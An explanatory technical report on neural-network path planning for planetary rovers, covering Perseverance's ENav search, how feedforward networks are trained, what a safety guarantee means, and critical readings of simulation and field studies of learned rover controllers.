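# Neural-network path planners for planetary rovers: what they can and cannot guarantee

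## How a rover drives itself, and where a neural network can fit in

A planetary rover is a wheeled robot that carries instruments across the surface of another world. Its path-planning software works out where the wheels should go next, given a goal and camera images of the ground in between. Engineers usually write such planners as explicit rules and searches. A planner can also use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples or trial and error. Neural networks have been prominent in mobile robot research since the late 1990s, according to Wong, Yang and colleagues in *Adaptive and Intelligent Navigation of Autonomous Planetary Rovers*. They can run quickly and learn patterns that nobody wrote down, but it is harder to guarantee how they will behave on unfamiliar ground.

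NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021, does most of its own driving. In October 2026 it became the most travelled vehicle on any other world (NASA, 2026), and collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that it drove itself for more than 90 percent of its 45.22 km. Its self-driving system, AutoNav, plans paths on board with ENav (Enhanced Navigation), a conventional search program that lists possible paths, ranks them and tests the best ones. ENav does not use a neural network. Most proposals for a learned planner either add a network to a program like this or try to replace it.

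### Why nobody steers from Earth

Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover and runs it for NASA. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. If a driver on Earth saw a rock on a live picture and braked, the command would reach the rover 25 minutes after the camera recorded the rock. At its top speed of 4.2 cm per second, the rover would have rolled another 63 metres by then.

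In practice the gap is much longer, because the drivers normally send commands once a day. The commands go straight from NASA's Deep Space Network to an antenna on the rover, at a far lower data rate than the rover's own link to the orbiters overhead (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, 2020). The drivers study images and terrain data, sketch a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and transmit it. After that the rover is "on its own", in the words of JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), and it may stay so for days. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports a stretch of 699.9 metres over three sols, or Martian days, for which no human supplied a path. The drivers could not have planned every metre of such a stretch from the last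 images they received, because distant ground appears at low resolution and rocks and ridges hide part of it.

Nobody can repair a rover on Mars, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) calls recovery from a mobility failure impossible. The rover Spirit, for example, ended its travels stuck in soft sand. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting requirement as zero tolerance for mechanical damage or for any situation the rover cannot get out of. It identifies the combination of this requirement and the weak onboard computer as the main obstacle to better self-driving.

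### One planning cycle of ENav

The fullest step-by-step account is in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020), which uses ENav as the baseline for its experiments. The settings below come from that paper.

The cycle begins with two cameras photographing the same scene from slightly different positions. A co-processor matches each patch of the left image to a patch of the right one. A near rock shifts further sideways between the two images than a far one, so the size of the shift gives the distance. These distances produce a 3D point cloud. ENav sorts the points into the cells of a heightmap, a grid of ground heights centred on the rover, and gives each cell the average height of its points.

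ENav uses the heightmap to build a second grid, the costmap, which is coarser but covers more ground. For each cell it fits a flat plane to the terrain. The slope of the plane gives the tilt, and the average squared distance of the points from the plane gives the roughness. The cell's cost is a weighted sum of tilt, roughness and the minimum time needed to cross it. The cost is infinite if the tilt is extreme, if the plane fit fails, or if the cell lies in an area that the human drivers have put off limits. Cells that the cameras have not yet covered get a finite cost, higher than that of flat ground, so the planner can still route through unseen terrain.

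ENav next builds a tree of candidate paths. Perseverance cannot steer and drive at the same time, so every path consists of turns in place and arcs of constant curvature. The tree starts with 14 options for turning in place, including no turn. Each leads to 11 three-metre arcs of different curvatures, and each of those leads to 11 more. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, all reaching about six metres ahead. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives about 1,700 paths for the flown version.

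ENav then ranks the paths by cost. A path's cost includes the time its manoeuvres take, which favours paths with less steering, and the costmap values sampled along it. ENav also adds the estimated cost of getting from the end of the path to the goal, computed with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route through a grid. Daftry and colleagues in effect describe the total as the estimated time to the goal with a penalty for rough ground.

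A low-cost path could still wedge the rover on a rock, so ENav next runs a clearance check called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Starting with the lowest-cost path, ACE uses worst-case bounds to test whether tilt, suspension angles and the gap under the belly stay within limits at regular points along the path. If any position fails, ENav rejects the whole path and checks the next on the list. A path that passes gets a finite cost, which is higher the closer the rover would come to its limits. ENav stops after a set number of evaluations, 275 in these experiments, and takes the lowest-cost path that passed.

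The rover ranks paths because checking all of them would take too long. At one check every 25 cm, the 154 first arcs and 1,694 second arcs would need 12 checks each, more than 22,000 in all. Each check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's main processor, a radiation-hardened 133 MHz chip that uses about half its cycles for housekeeping, so checking the full tree would take over three minutes. A budget of 275 checks takes three to four seconds and covers about eleven complete paths.

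After choosing a six-metre path, the rover drives only the first metre of it, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, then takes new images and plans again. The far end of each path doesn't matter much because the rover replans before reaching it.

Earlier rovers such as Curiosity stopped between steps to process images. Perseverance does most of its computing while driving, and McHenry and colleagues explain that this adds uncertainty. ENav must plan each motion from where it expects the rover to be when the current one ends, and its newest map data come from images two steps old. The main source of error is slip, the share of commanded wheel motion that does not become motion over the ground. To allow for slip, ENav enlarges the patches of ground that the clearance check examines under each wheel, especially further along the path. It also re-evaluates the chosen motion with a new position estimate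 just before the rover executes it.

Two things can go wrong without endangering the rover. If ENav has not found a path by the time the rover finishes the current metre, the rover stops and waits, which the engineers call overthinking. If ENav finds no path at all, the drive fails and people on Earth have to resolve the problem.

Rankin and colleagues report that AutoNav's terrain analysis is geometric only, so flat sand and flat bedrock produce the same heightmap, and human drivers must mark sand traps and other hidden hazards by hand. The drivers also draw "keep-in zones", which NASA describes as the only areas where the self-driving software may pick routes. A neural network could help in two places. It could assess the soil, which AutoNav's terrain analysis ignores, and it could improve the ranking of candidate paths, which doesn't account for what the clearance check will find. Among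 dense rocks, the top-ranked candidates can fail that check one after another, using up planning time.

### Feedforward networks and how they learn

A feedforward network is a neural network in which signals pass from inputs to outputs through layers of weighted sums, with no loops. Its building block, the unit, computes

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$ values are inputs, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are the adjustable numbers, and $\varphi$ is the activation function, a fixed curve that bends the result.

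Suppose a toy rover has two sensors that report the clear distance to the left and to the right, each as a fraction of the sensor's range. A single unit steers it, with weights of −1 for left and +1 for right, no offset, and the S-shaped curve tanh as its activation function. A positive output means "turn right". If a rock is close on the left, the readings might be 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The weighted sum is then 0.7, the output is tanh(0.7) ≈ 0.60, and the rover turns right, away from the rock. If a wide rock is dead ahead and both sensors read 0.2, the sum and the output are both zero, so the rover drives straight into the rock.

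With the offset at zero, no choice of weights makes this unit give a firm right turn for every pair of small equal readings and a straight course for every pair of large ones. A second layer solves the problem because units in the first layer can respond to particular combinations of readings, such as "both sides blocked", and units in the second can combine those responses into a command. The extra layer helps only because of the activation function. Without it, a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. For maps and images, designers use convolutional networks, which are feedforward networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position in the grid.

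Designers find the weights by training, and rover research has used several methods. The most common is back-propagation, which needs examples with known correct answers. For each example, it runs the network forward, measures the error, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find how much each weight contributed. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the toy rover, if the correct answer was a full right turn, 1.0, and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$, the slope for the right-hand weight is $(y-1)\,\varphi'(0.7)\,x_2 \approx -0.40 \times 0.63 \times 0.9 \approx -0.23$. With a step size of 0.5, that weight rises from 1 to about 1.11, and the left-hand weight rises from −1 to about −0.97. On the same readings, the output then rises from 0.60 to 0.67. Training repeats this over many thousands of examples.

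Evolution can train a network without being given the right answers, using only a score for each whole drive. The designer treats all the network's weights as one list, creates a population of random lists, and has the network steer a simulated rover with each one. The program keeps the lists that score best and makes new ones by mixing them and adding small random changes. After enough generations, the population steers well, at least in the simulator and by the measure the designer chose.

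Reinforcement learning also works by trial, but it assigns credit to single moves instead of whole drives. Q-learning, a common form that appears in several of the systems Wong and colleagues survey, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move the program updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

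Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new situation, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A network can replace the table of $Q$ values, and back-propagation then shrinks the term in brackets. Wong and colleagues describe one such system for avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. They point out that its designers assumed every dynamic quantity is known at every instant, which is often false outside a simulator.

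Each of these methods improves a score on the situations that came up in training. A penalty for collisions makes collisions rarer in those situations but does not rule them out. It gives less assurance on terrain that differs from the training terrain, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

### Three jobs for a network

A neural network can score the terrain and leave the planning to ENav. Chiu and colleagues trained a model to do this on about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving. The rover already estimates its slip by comparing wheel odometry, the distance its wheels should have covered, with visual odometry, which tracks ground features from image to image. If the wheels turn through one metre and the rover advances 0.7 metres, slip is 0.3. The model learns how the ground's appearance relates to the slip that followed, and it gives every pixel of a new image a hazard score.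 A modified ENav projects the scores onto its map, adds a penalty to cells whose average score passes a threshold, and rules out cells above a maximum. The clearance check still runs afterwards. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (Momennasab, 2021) describes an earlier program, SPOC, that sorts terrain by type and has been used to find slippery ground in images from Curiosity.

If the network rates sand as firm, no later step will correct the error, because the clearance check does not measure grip. In the design of Chiu and colleagues, the scores can only add penalties to paths, so a network that missed all sand would leave the rover on roughly the path plain ENav would have chosen. The danger is that drivers who trust the scores may stop marking sand by hand. The opposite error, rating firm ground as sand, leads to detours or a failed drive. It can also push the rover off good ground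 and onto sand that the network missed.

Abcouwer and colleagues, and later Daftry and colleagues with a planner called MLNav, used a neural network to improve the ranking of candidate paths by predicting the results of the clearance check. From the heightmap, the network estimates the probability that the check would fail at each cell for each of eight headings 45 degrees apart. It runs once for the whole map, so the planner can then score each path by looking up these probabilities. The planner includes them in its ranking, then runs the actual clearance check on the paths in the new order.

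A bad guess by the network mostly wastes time. Daftry and colleagues argue that the chosen path is safe however poor the network is, since the rover never drives a path that has not passed the check. That argument is sound, but it covers only the hazards the check tests for, and sand is not one of them. The order of the list can also affect which passing path the rover takes, because a search that stops at the first success may choose one that passes only narrowly. Daftry and colleagues note that requiring a minimum number of checks protects against this.

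**Steering directly.** In the third arrangement, the network takes in sensor readings and its outputs go straight to the wheels or steering, with no list of paths and no check. One system in the survey by Wong and colleagues comes close to this. It divides the robot's field of view into six segments, and a network picks the safest direction past the obstacles while keeping roughly to the desired course.

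When a neural network steers the rover directly, its errors become steering errors. Such a rover could keep reactive safety checks on tilt and suspension like Perseverance's, but these respond only to the vehicle's current state, so a wheel might already be on a rock when they trigger. Until then, avoiding the hazard depends on the network's weights. Daftry and colleagues objected in 2022 that learning-based methods lack the mathematical framework to guarantee correctness, which they consider strictly necessary on Mars. That objection applies most strongly to direct steering.

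One recent use of AI to plan Mars drives falls outside all three. In December 2025, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, chose the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives. It ran on Earth before the drives, and JPL's engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

### What a guarantee is

"This planner is safe" is not yet a promise that anyone could check. A guarantee needs a property, meaning a precise statement about what the rover will or will not do, and the assumptions under which the statement holds. If it is statistical, it also needs a probability. For a vehicle the property should concern the closed loop, that is, network, vehicle, sensors and ground taken together, since each command changes what the cameras record next. In symbols, one common form is

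$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0,\ d \in D \text{ and } t \ge 0:\quad x_t \notin U$$

Under a worst-case guarantee, the rover never enters the set $U$ of unsafe states, whatever its starting state $x_0$ in the set $X_0$ and whatever the disturbance $d$ in the set $D$, such as a bounded amount of slip. Under a statistical guarantee, the rover stays out of $U$ for the length of a drive with probability at least $1-\delta$, on terrain drawn at random from a stated source.

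A guarantee depends heavily on the set of conditions it covers. ENav's clearance check supports a statement like "the belly will not touch the ground on the next metre", provided the heightmap is accurate and slip stays within the margin that the enlarged wheel patches allow. In loose sand, slip can exceed that margin, and the guarantee no longer applies even though the calculation is correct.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as hitting a rock, and a progress property requires that something good eventually happens, such as reaching the goal. A one-line proof shows that a planner that never moves the rover will never drive it into a rock, on any terrain and under almost any assumptions, but such a planner is useless because it never reaches the goal. Reinforcement learning can accidentally produce a planner that behaves much like this if the penalty for a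 collision is large and the reward for arriving is small.

A collision shows at a definite moment that a safety property has failed, but no amount of waiting can show that the rover will never arrive, so engineers set a deadline, and simulated trials count a timeout as a failure. The usual success rate therefore doesn't separate timeouts from crashes. A planner that completes 70 percent of its drives might have stopped safely in the other 30 percent or crashed in all of them. In simulations by Daftry and colleagues, every failure was a timeout or a failure to find a path, and none violated safety limits.

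Perseverance's drivers choose between the two kinds of property when they select a driving mode. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode called AVOID_ALL, in which the rover goes around obstacles. In another mode, GUARDED, the rover assesses the terrain in the same way but stops when something blocks the path. GUARDED mode accounts for 257 metres of the more than 42 km driven.

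Evidence for a guarantee can come from several sources. A small simulation can show that a network can steer at all. Thousands of simulated drives yield a failure rate, valid for terrain like that in the simulator. Recorded Martian terrain and test rovers on Earth allow engineers to check that rate against real images and real soil, and the record on Mars and in orbit shows what has worked over years of use. Mathematical proof covers every case, but only within a model of the rover. With an independent safety check, the guarantee depends on a simpler program instead of the network. Engineers must decide whether all this evidence is enough during flight qualification, the documented process by which a mission accepts that software and hardware are fit to fly.

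## Small simulations of networks that steer the rover directly

A small network that steers a rover directly usually works from the current sensor readings alone. Otte, in *A Survey of Machine Learning Approaches to Robotic Path-Planning*, uses "reactive" for planners that follow a few simple rules, and describes them as short-sighted because each action depends on the robot's immediate surroundings. ENav can choose a detour because it estimates the cost of the rest of the route. A small steering network usually has no such estimate, but it needs only a few dozen multiplications per command, which suits a slow computer.

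Between 2006 and 2018, several researchers trained networks to steer rovers directly, nearly always in simulation. Since 2025, others have revived the idea with reinforcement learning and much larger networks.

### A network with 17 parameters

The network in Bassil (2012), *Neural Network Model for Path-Planning Of Robotic Rover Systems*, is the easiest of these to follow by hand because he printed its starting weights and some of the arithmetic. Built for a simulated rover, it has two inputs (which Bassil says come from the rover's obstacle sensors), three hidden units, and two outputs that drive the motors. The hidden units use the sigmoid function $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the outputs are plain weighted sums. Each hidden unit has two weights and an offset, and each output has three weights and an offset, so the network has 3 × 3 + 2 × 4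 = 17 adjustable numbers. Because the hidden values stay between 0 and 1, the outputs stay within a fixed range whatever the sensors report.

Bassil's worked example uses the input (0, 0) and the target output (1, 1). With both inputs at zero, the sensor weights drop out and only the hidden units' offsets count:

$$h_0 = \sigma(0.10) \approx 0.524,\quad h_1 = \sigma(0.21) \approx 0.552,\quad h_2 = \sigma(0.69) \approx 0.665$$

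The outputs are then

$$o_0 = 0.11h_0 + 0.03h_1 + 0.52h_2 + 0.41 \approx 0.83$$

$$o_1 = 0.93h_0 + 0.14h_1 + 0.79h_2 + 0.66 \approx 1.75$$

The error is the target minus the output, so it is 0.17 for the first output and −0.75 for the second. To correct an output weight, back-propagation adds the learning rate (0.25 here) times the hidden value times the error. For the two weights that lead from $h_0$ this gives

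$$0.11 + 0.25 \times 0.524 \times 0.17 \approx 0.132$$

$$0.93 + 0.25 \times 0.524 \times (-0.75) \approx 0.832$$

Bassil prints the second error as +0.74994 but uses −0.74994 in the update. The negative value is correct because the second output was too high, so its weight has to fall. With the printed sign, the weight would have risen to about 1.03 and made the error worse.

Correcting all eight output weights in this way moves the outputs to about 0.92 and 1.37, which roughly halves both errors. The six sensor weights do not change, because a weight's correction is proportional to its input and both inputs were zero. The network can therefore learn about obstacles only from examples with other inputs, which Bassil does not list.

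His test was a single drive. The rover started at (0, 0), the goal was at (11.73, 0), and an obstacle blocked the straight line between them. The rover climbed diagonally to (5.672, 5.898) and then came down to the goal. The length of that path is

$$\sqrt{5.672^2 + 5.898^2} + \sqrt{6.058^2 + 5.898^2} \approx 16.6$$

which is 42 percent more than the straight line. Bassil does not state the size of the obstacle, so it is unclear how much of the detour was necessary. He also describes no wheels, soil or sensor noise. The simulated rover is in effect a point moving across a plane.

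It is also unclear how the rover found the goal. If both inputs come from obstacle sensors, neither gives the goal's position, and a feedforward network does not store the rover's earlier positions. The inputs may instead have been the rover's coordinates. In the worked example, the input (0, 0) is also the starting position, and the target (1, 1) lies on the diagonal along which the rover set off. If the inputs were coordinates, the network may have learned the points of one route around one known obstacle. Bassil writes that the rover needs no previous knowledge of obstacles, but *A Novel Deep Neural Network Architecture for Mars Visual Navigation* (Zhang, Xia and Shen, 2018) lists his network among methods that do need it.

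On either reading, one successful drive says almost nothing about how often the rover would fail. If a planner fails on a share $p$ of drives, it completes $n$ independent drives without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that $n$ clean drives leave open, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At 95 percent confidence, one clean drive shows only that the failure rate is below 95 percent, and 100 clean drives show that it is below about 3 percent. These limits apply only to terrain from the same source as the test terrain. Bassil showed that back-propagation can fit a mapping from two numbers to a motor command. He also claimed that neural networks tolerate cosmic rays, but that claim assumes thousands of neurons and his network has seven.

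### Controllers evolved in one arena

Back-propagation needs the correct commands, which are often hard to supply on rough ground. Peniak, Bentley and colleagues avoided this problem by evolving the network's weights in their 2010 paper, *An island-model framework for evolving neuro-controllers for planetary rover control*. They used a rigid-body physics library to build a 3D simulation of a six-wheeled rover. The rover was about 2.9 metres long and 775 kg, roughly the size and mass of Curiosity.

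The simulated rover has 18 infrared distance sensors. Six face sideways, reach three metres, and report only whether an obstacle is present. The other twelve point down from the mast at 45 degrees and meet the ground about three metres ahead. A rock returns a stronger signal than flat ground does, and a hole returns none, so the software converts each of these readings to 1 for "rock or hole" and 0 for "safe". The signal threshold for detecting a rock evolves together with the network's weights.

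The 18 readings, the rover's speed and its steering angle feed directly into two outputs, speed and steering. The network has no hidden layer and 42 weights, counting two offsets. Peniak and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that a hidden layer did not help. A single layer can be enough because the readings are zero on safe ground, so the offset can set a straight course. If the weights for the left and right sensors differ, the rover can still turn when every sensor detects an obstacle.

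Each evolutionary run had eight populations of ten controllers, called islands. Every five generations, the best controller on each island moved to another island. Each controller drove ten times per generation from random positions, for up to 3,000 control steps, and evolution lasted 100 generations. That makes up to 80,000 drives per run, all in the same 60 × 60 metre arena. It had slopes, holes, rough patches and six rocks, and obstacles covered 111 of its 3,600 square metres.

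The score for a controller was

$$F = \frac{1}{S\,T}\sum S_p \times S_t$$

where $S$ is the number of steps per drive, $T$ the number of drives, $S_p$ the speed as a share of the maximum, and $S_t$ a number that falls from 1 with straight wheels to 0 at a steering angle of 30 degrees. The sum runs over every step of every drive. The score contains no goal, so it rewards driving fast and straight, and the evolved rovers did exactly that, turning only when they met an obstacle.

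The score also drops very little when the rover is lost. A drive ends when the rover falls into a hole, and the rover earns nothing for the remaining steps. If it falls after 2,400 of 3,000 steps in one drive out of ten, it loses the points for 600 of 30,000 steps, or 2 percent of the maximum score. Keeping the wheels 0.6 degrees off straight for all ten drives would lower the score by the same amount. A controller with a high score may therefore still drive the rover into holes, and readers cannot tell from the score how often.

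Peniak and colleagues report that effective behaviour emerged in all 20 evolutionary runs. The island method scored slightly higher than ordinary evolution and took about five hours instead of almost two days. They call the evolved controllers robust and reliable, but they scored them only in the arena where they had evolved, so the results cover a single terrain. They did not report a rate of falls or collisions.

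In *Evolutionary Neural Network-Based Obstacle Avoidance for a Planetary Exploration Rover*, a thesis at Carleton University, Ye tried to cover a wider range of environments by dividing them into categories and evolving a network for each. Each network steered the simulated rover through a sequence of targets. Ye reported that the controllers adapted to new environments and produced satisfactory paths with little computation.

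When a rover has several networks, each for its own category of terrain, a selector has to choose between them, and a wrong choice puts a network on ground it never trained on. The selector therefore needs a guarantee too, not just each network. *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026) has the long-term aim of building a pool of controllers for different terrains, and it tested how well a robot could tell flat ground from rough ground by recording its own 3D orientation. Using orientation to recognize terrain has a safety drawback, because the robot tilts only after its wheels are on the rough ground.

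### Steering from laser scans

Designers of laboratory robots have used similar networks with better sensors. In *A neural network approach to navigation of a mobile robot*, Shamsfakhr and Sadeghibigham (2017) steered a simulated wheeled robot using a laser scanner that measures 181 distances across a half circle. They compressed each scan into 30 numbers that keep 96 percent of the variation in the data, then fed these to a feedforward network that output only the steering angle.

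A robot that always turns towards its target can get stuck inside a U-shaped obstacle. To deal with this weakness of reactive steering, they used two networks. When the target was in front of the robot, a network with hidden layers of 17 and 9 units steered. When the target was behind it, a smaller network with hidden layers of 6 and 3 units steered the robot along the nearest side of the obstacle until it had got past.

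Each network learned from 3,000 examples in which a person had chosen the steering angle, and the researchers acknowledge that these choices were often imprecise. On held-back examples, the mean squared error was about 15 for the larger network and 10 for the smaller one. If the angles were in degrees, the typical errors would be about 4 and 3 degrees. These figures measure how closely each network copies a person on single scans. When a network steers the robot continuously, such errors can add up until the robot is somewhere that the examples did not cover.

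The scans came from 24 real homes, but the driving was simulated. Shamsfakhr and Sadeghibigham showed four runs, two with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones, on a map 200 metres square. The robot averaged 0.40 to 0.43 metres per second against a maximum of 0.5. The simulation assumes that the wheels never slip, a tolerable assumption on a floor but a very poor one on sand. Even if all four runs were free of collisions, the failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent by the formula above.

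Some researchers have moved such networks onto real machines. Forrest (2006), in *A Neural Network Control System for the Segway Robotic Mobility Platform*, trained an obstacle-avoidance network in simulation, where he could control the difficulty of the course and filter the training data, and then tried it on a real wheeled platform made by Segway. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses current tools to train networks in one simulator, test them in another and run them on real robots, and compares the results with Nav2, a widely used conventional navigation system. These studies test whether steering learned in simulation can work on a physical robot. A planetary rover would also have to handle slopes and loose soil, and it could not be rescued.

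### Choosing moves from orbital images

Zhang and colleagues used images instead of distance sensors. Their deep network, DB-Net, takes a 128 × 128 pixel image of Mars from orbit, a version of that image showing only edges, and a third input that marks the target. Its first layers shrink these to a 28 × 28 grid. One branch then condenses the whole grid into ten numbers, and another produces ten numbers for the rover's current position. The final layer combines them into a value for a move in each of eight compass directions, and the rover takes the move with the highest value.

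The data came from 10,000 images with seven optimal paths for each. The researchers kept one seventh of the data for testing and state that the network had not seen the test images. DB-Net reached the target without entering a risky area in 93.3 percent of tests. The Value Iteration Network, an older design that spreads information about the target across the map by applying the same layer many times, succeeded in 79.4 percent. It also took almost twice as long as DB-Net for each pass through the training data. When Zhang and colleagues removed the branch of DB-Net that condenses the whole map, success fell to 63.2 percent, so the network relies on the wider view that a purely reactive planner lacks.

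DB-Net matched the optimal path in 95.6 percent of steps. If every differing move had ended in a crash, a 20-step drive would have succeeded only $0.956^{20} \approx 41$ percent of the time. Most of these moves must therefore have been harmless, probably because several routes were about equally good. This makes accuracy per step a poor guide to safety.

The failure rate of 6.7 percent, or about one drive in 15, is the clearest in this early work, and it comes from many images of real Martian ground that were not used in training. But the simulated rover is a point that moves exactly one cell in the chosen direction, always has its correct position, and cannot slip or tip over. At this scale the network is choosing a route, and another program would still have to steer around rocks too small to see from orbit.

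### Reinforcement learning for simulated rovers

More recent studies of direct steering simulate the vehicle and its physics. *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cross-Domain Navigation* (Santra, Robbins and Yoshida, 2025) trained a network to drive a four-wheeled farm rover in a simulated orchard, then tested it on simulated lunar ground without further training. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour.

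The network has 12 inputs, which cover the rover's position and heading, the distance and direction to the goal, the four wheel speeds, and two signals from the front and rear cameras that indicate an obstacle. It has hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 units and about 26,600 adjustable parameters in total. Its outputs set the rover's forward and turning speeds. Each training area was 15 metres square and had ten trees at random positions. For the lunar test, the researchers replaced the trees with grey boulders, lowered the gravity and friction, and placed the goal outside the areas the rover had crossed in training.

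The researchers count an attempt as a failure if the rover hits an obstacle, leaves the area or runs out of time. Over ten test runs, each with at least 169 attempts, the rover succeeded 46.69 percent of the time on average and 73.33 percent in the best run. The researchers describe this as a high level of effectiveness for a network that had never trained on lunar ground. But the failure rate is very high for a rover that nobody can repair, and they do not say how much of it the change of terrain caused. They judged progress on the farm by how often the reward spiked, so there is no farm success rate to compare with the lunar one.

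Santra and colleagues also leave unclear how the rover failed. They write that the rovers avoided collisions in all cases, but then explain that obstacles near the starting point caused many failures because a collision resets the rover immediately. These statements contradict each other, so the share of crashes among the failures is unknown.

The reward may explain some of the timeouts. The rover receives +1 for not having ended its attempt and +20 for reaching the goal. If it receives the +1 at every step, as the published table suggests, the total for continuing indefinitely approaches $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ with the discount factor of 0.99, five times the reward for reaching the goal. Other terms also reward the rover for being close to the goal. A network that maximised this reward might therefore circle near the goal until time ran out, satisfying the safety property but failing the progress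 property.

Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026), in *OWLS*, tested a learned driving network on a larger set of unseen terrains. The network, NoMaD, had learned from more than 100 hours of driving data from various robots. It proposes short trajectories from camera images, and the researchers always chose the one that ended closest to a goal ten metres away. A simulated Perseverance reached the goal on 23 of 100 computer-generated Martian terrains, and a simulated Pragyan, India's lunar rover, reached it on 35 of 100 lunar ones. Because every attempt used a different terrain, the Martian result can be used to estimate NoMaD's success rate on Martian terrain from this generator, which is probably between 16 and 32 percent.

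Ku and colleagues also tested their own system, in which a vision-language model scores the ground and a conventional planner finds the fastest route over it. It reached 58 to 60 percent of the Martian goals and 75 to 77 percent of the lunar ones. They do not present this as a fair comparison with NoMaD, because NoMaD has no input for a goal at a given distance and direction.

Neither set of figures is a collision rate. Ku and colleagues count a drive as successful if the rover stays within 25 cm of the goal for one second before a 60-second limit expires, even if it scrapes a rock on the way. In all 77 of NoMaD's Martian failures, the rover stopped making progress, which a rock may or may not have caused.

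### From simulated soil to real soil

*Explore Where It Matters* (2026) explains that nearly all this training happens in simulation because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts, which a planetary rover cannot make on the real surface. The usual models of wheels on soil include slip and sinkage but leave out how soil gives way, flows and piles up when a wheel digs in. A network can therefore perform well in the simulator by relying on ground that is easier to drive on than real ground.

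One response is to vary the simulation so much that the network cannot depend on its details. In *Sim2Dust*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) tested this by training controllers in simulation to follow a moving target, then running them without further training on a small four-wheeled rover in a hall filled with basalt gravel. Their best controllers used DreamerV3, a learning method whose network carries a memory from step to step, so they are not strictly feedforward. With the target moving at 25 cm per second, a controller trained on one unchanging terrain strayed 4.4 cm from the target on average and pointed 7.1 degrees off. When the simulator also varied gravity, sensor noise and delays, the errors fell to 4.1 cm and 2.9 degrees. Giving each simulated rover a different terrain reduced them to 3.6 cm and 2.3 degrees.

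In this experiment, the varied physics and delays account for most of the improvement in heading, although Orsula and colleagues stress the value of varied terrain. At 15 cm per second, the varied terrain did not reduce the position error. The choice of learning method mattered more than varying the terrain or varying the physics and delays. Networks trained with PPO and with another common method, TD3, strayed about 12 to 15 cm.

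The task was also much easier than driving on Mars. The controllers received the target's relative position and heading but could not sense obstacles. Cameras around the hall tracked the rover's exact position, information that no rover on Mars can have. The study is therefore evidence of how closely a rover can follow a path on loose ground, but it leaves open whether the rover could find a safe path.

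*TADPO* (2026) describes a network that was trained in simulation and then drove a full-scale off-road vehicle on Earth. The paper reports that the network avoided a high percentage of the obstacles and slowed down to get around them. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time a network trained end to end by reinforcement learning, from sensors to controls, had driven a full-scale off-road vehicle.

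The most detailed rover study of this type is JPL's *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026). Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues trained a network to drive ERNEST, a 75 kg rover with four wheels and a motorized front axle that swings and tilts. Moving this axle lets the rover lift any one of its wheels. The network is given a path and decides how to drive along it, so the rover climbs over rocks instead of being steered around them.

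The network has 45 inputs, including the rover's distance from the path, its tilt, the forces at each wheel, and the height of the ground at 12 points in front of and beneath the rover. It has two hidden layers of 512 units each and three outputs, which set the forward speed and the two movements of the axle. The network updates these outputs twice a second. It has about 288,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 17 in Bassil's. The final layer limits the outputs to fixed ranges, so the network cannot command a speed above 0.2 metres per second.

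The training reward was

$$R = 2\,\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\delta^2 - 0.0001\,|\tau|$$

where $\Delta s$ is the progress along the path in one control period of $\Delta t$ = 0.5 seconds, $\delta$ the distance from the path, and $\tau$ the torque in the joint that tilts the axle. It contains no penalty for tipping over or hitting something. The network learned to avoid such events only as far as they slowed the rover down or pushed it off the path.

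Bouton and colleagues first tried to train one network on rock fields, steps, sand ripples and slopes together, and failed. They then trained a separate network for each type of ground, as Ye had done, but used the most recent million steps of experience from each to train a single new network. The rover therefore needs no selector that could choose the wrong network. Training the four networks took about 24 hours on a computing cluster, and training the final one took about 15 minutes.

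Without further training, this network drove the physical rover over all four types of ground. It also crossed a continuous row of rocks, an obstacle absent from its training that had trapped the rover when its axle hung loose. On a 20-degree slope of dry sand, the rover under the network's control fell 43 percent short of the distance its wheels and joints should have covered, compared with 82 percent with a passive suspension. On wet sand, the network drove the rover to the top, while the passive rover got stuck.

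The physical tests also revealed a fault in how the network interacted with real soil. On soft soil, an early version tended to get stuck repeating the same cycle of movements. Bouton and colleagues largely fixed this by adding the network's latest command to its inputs.

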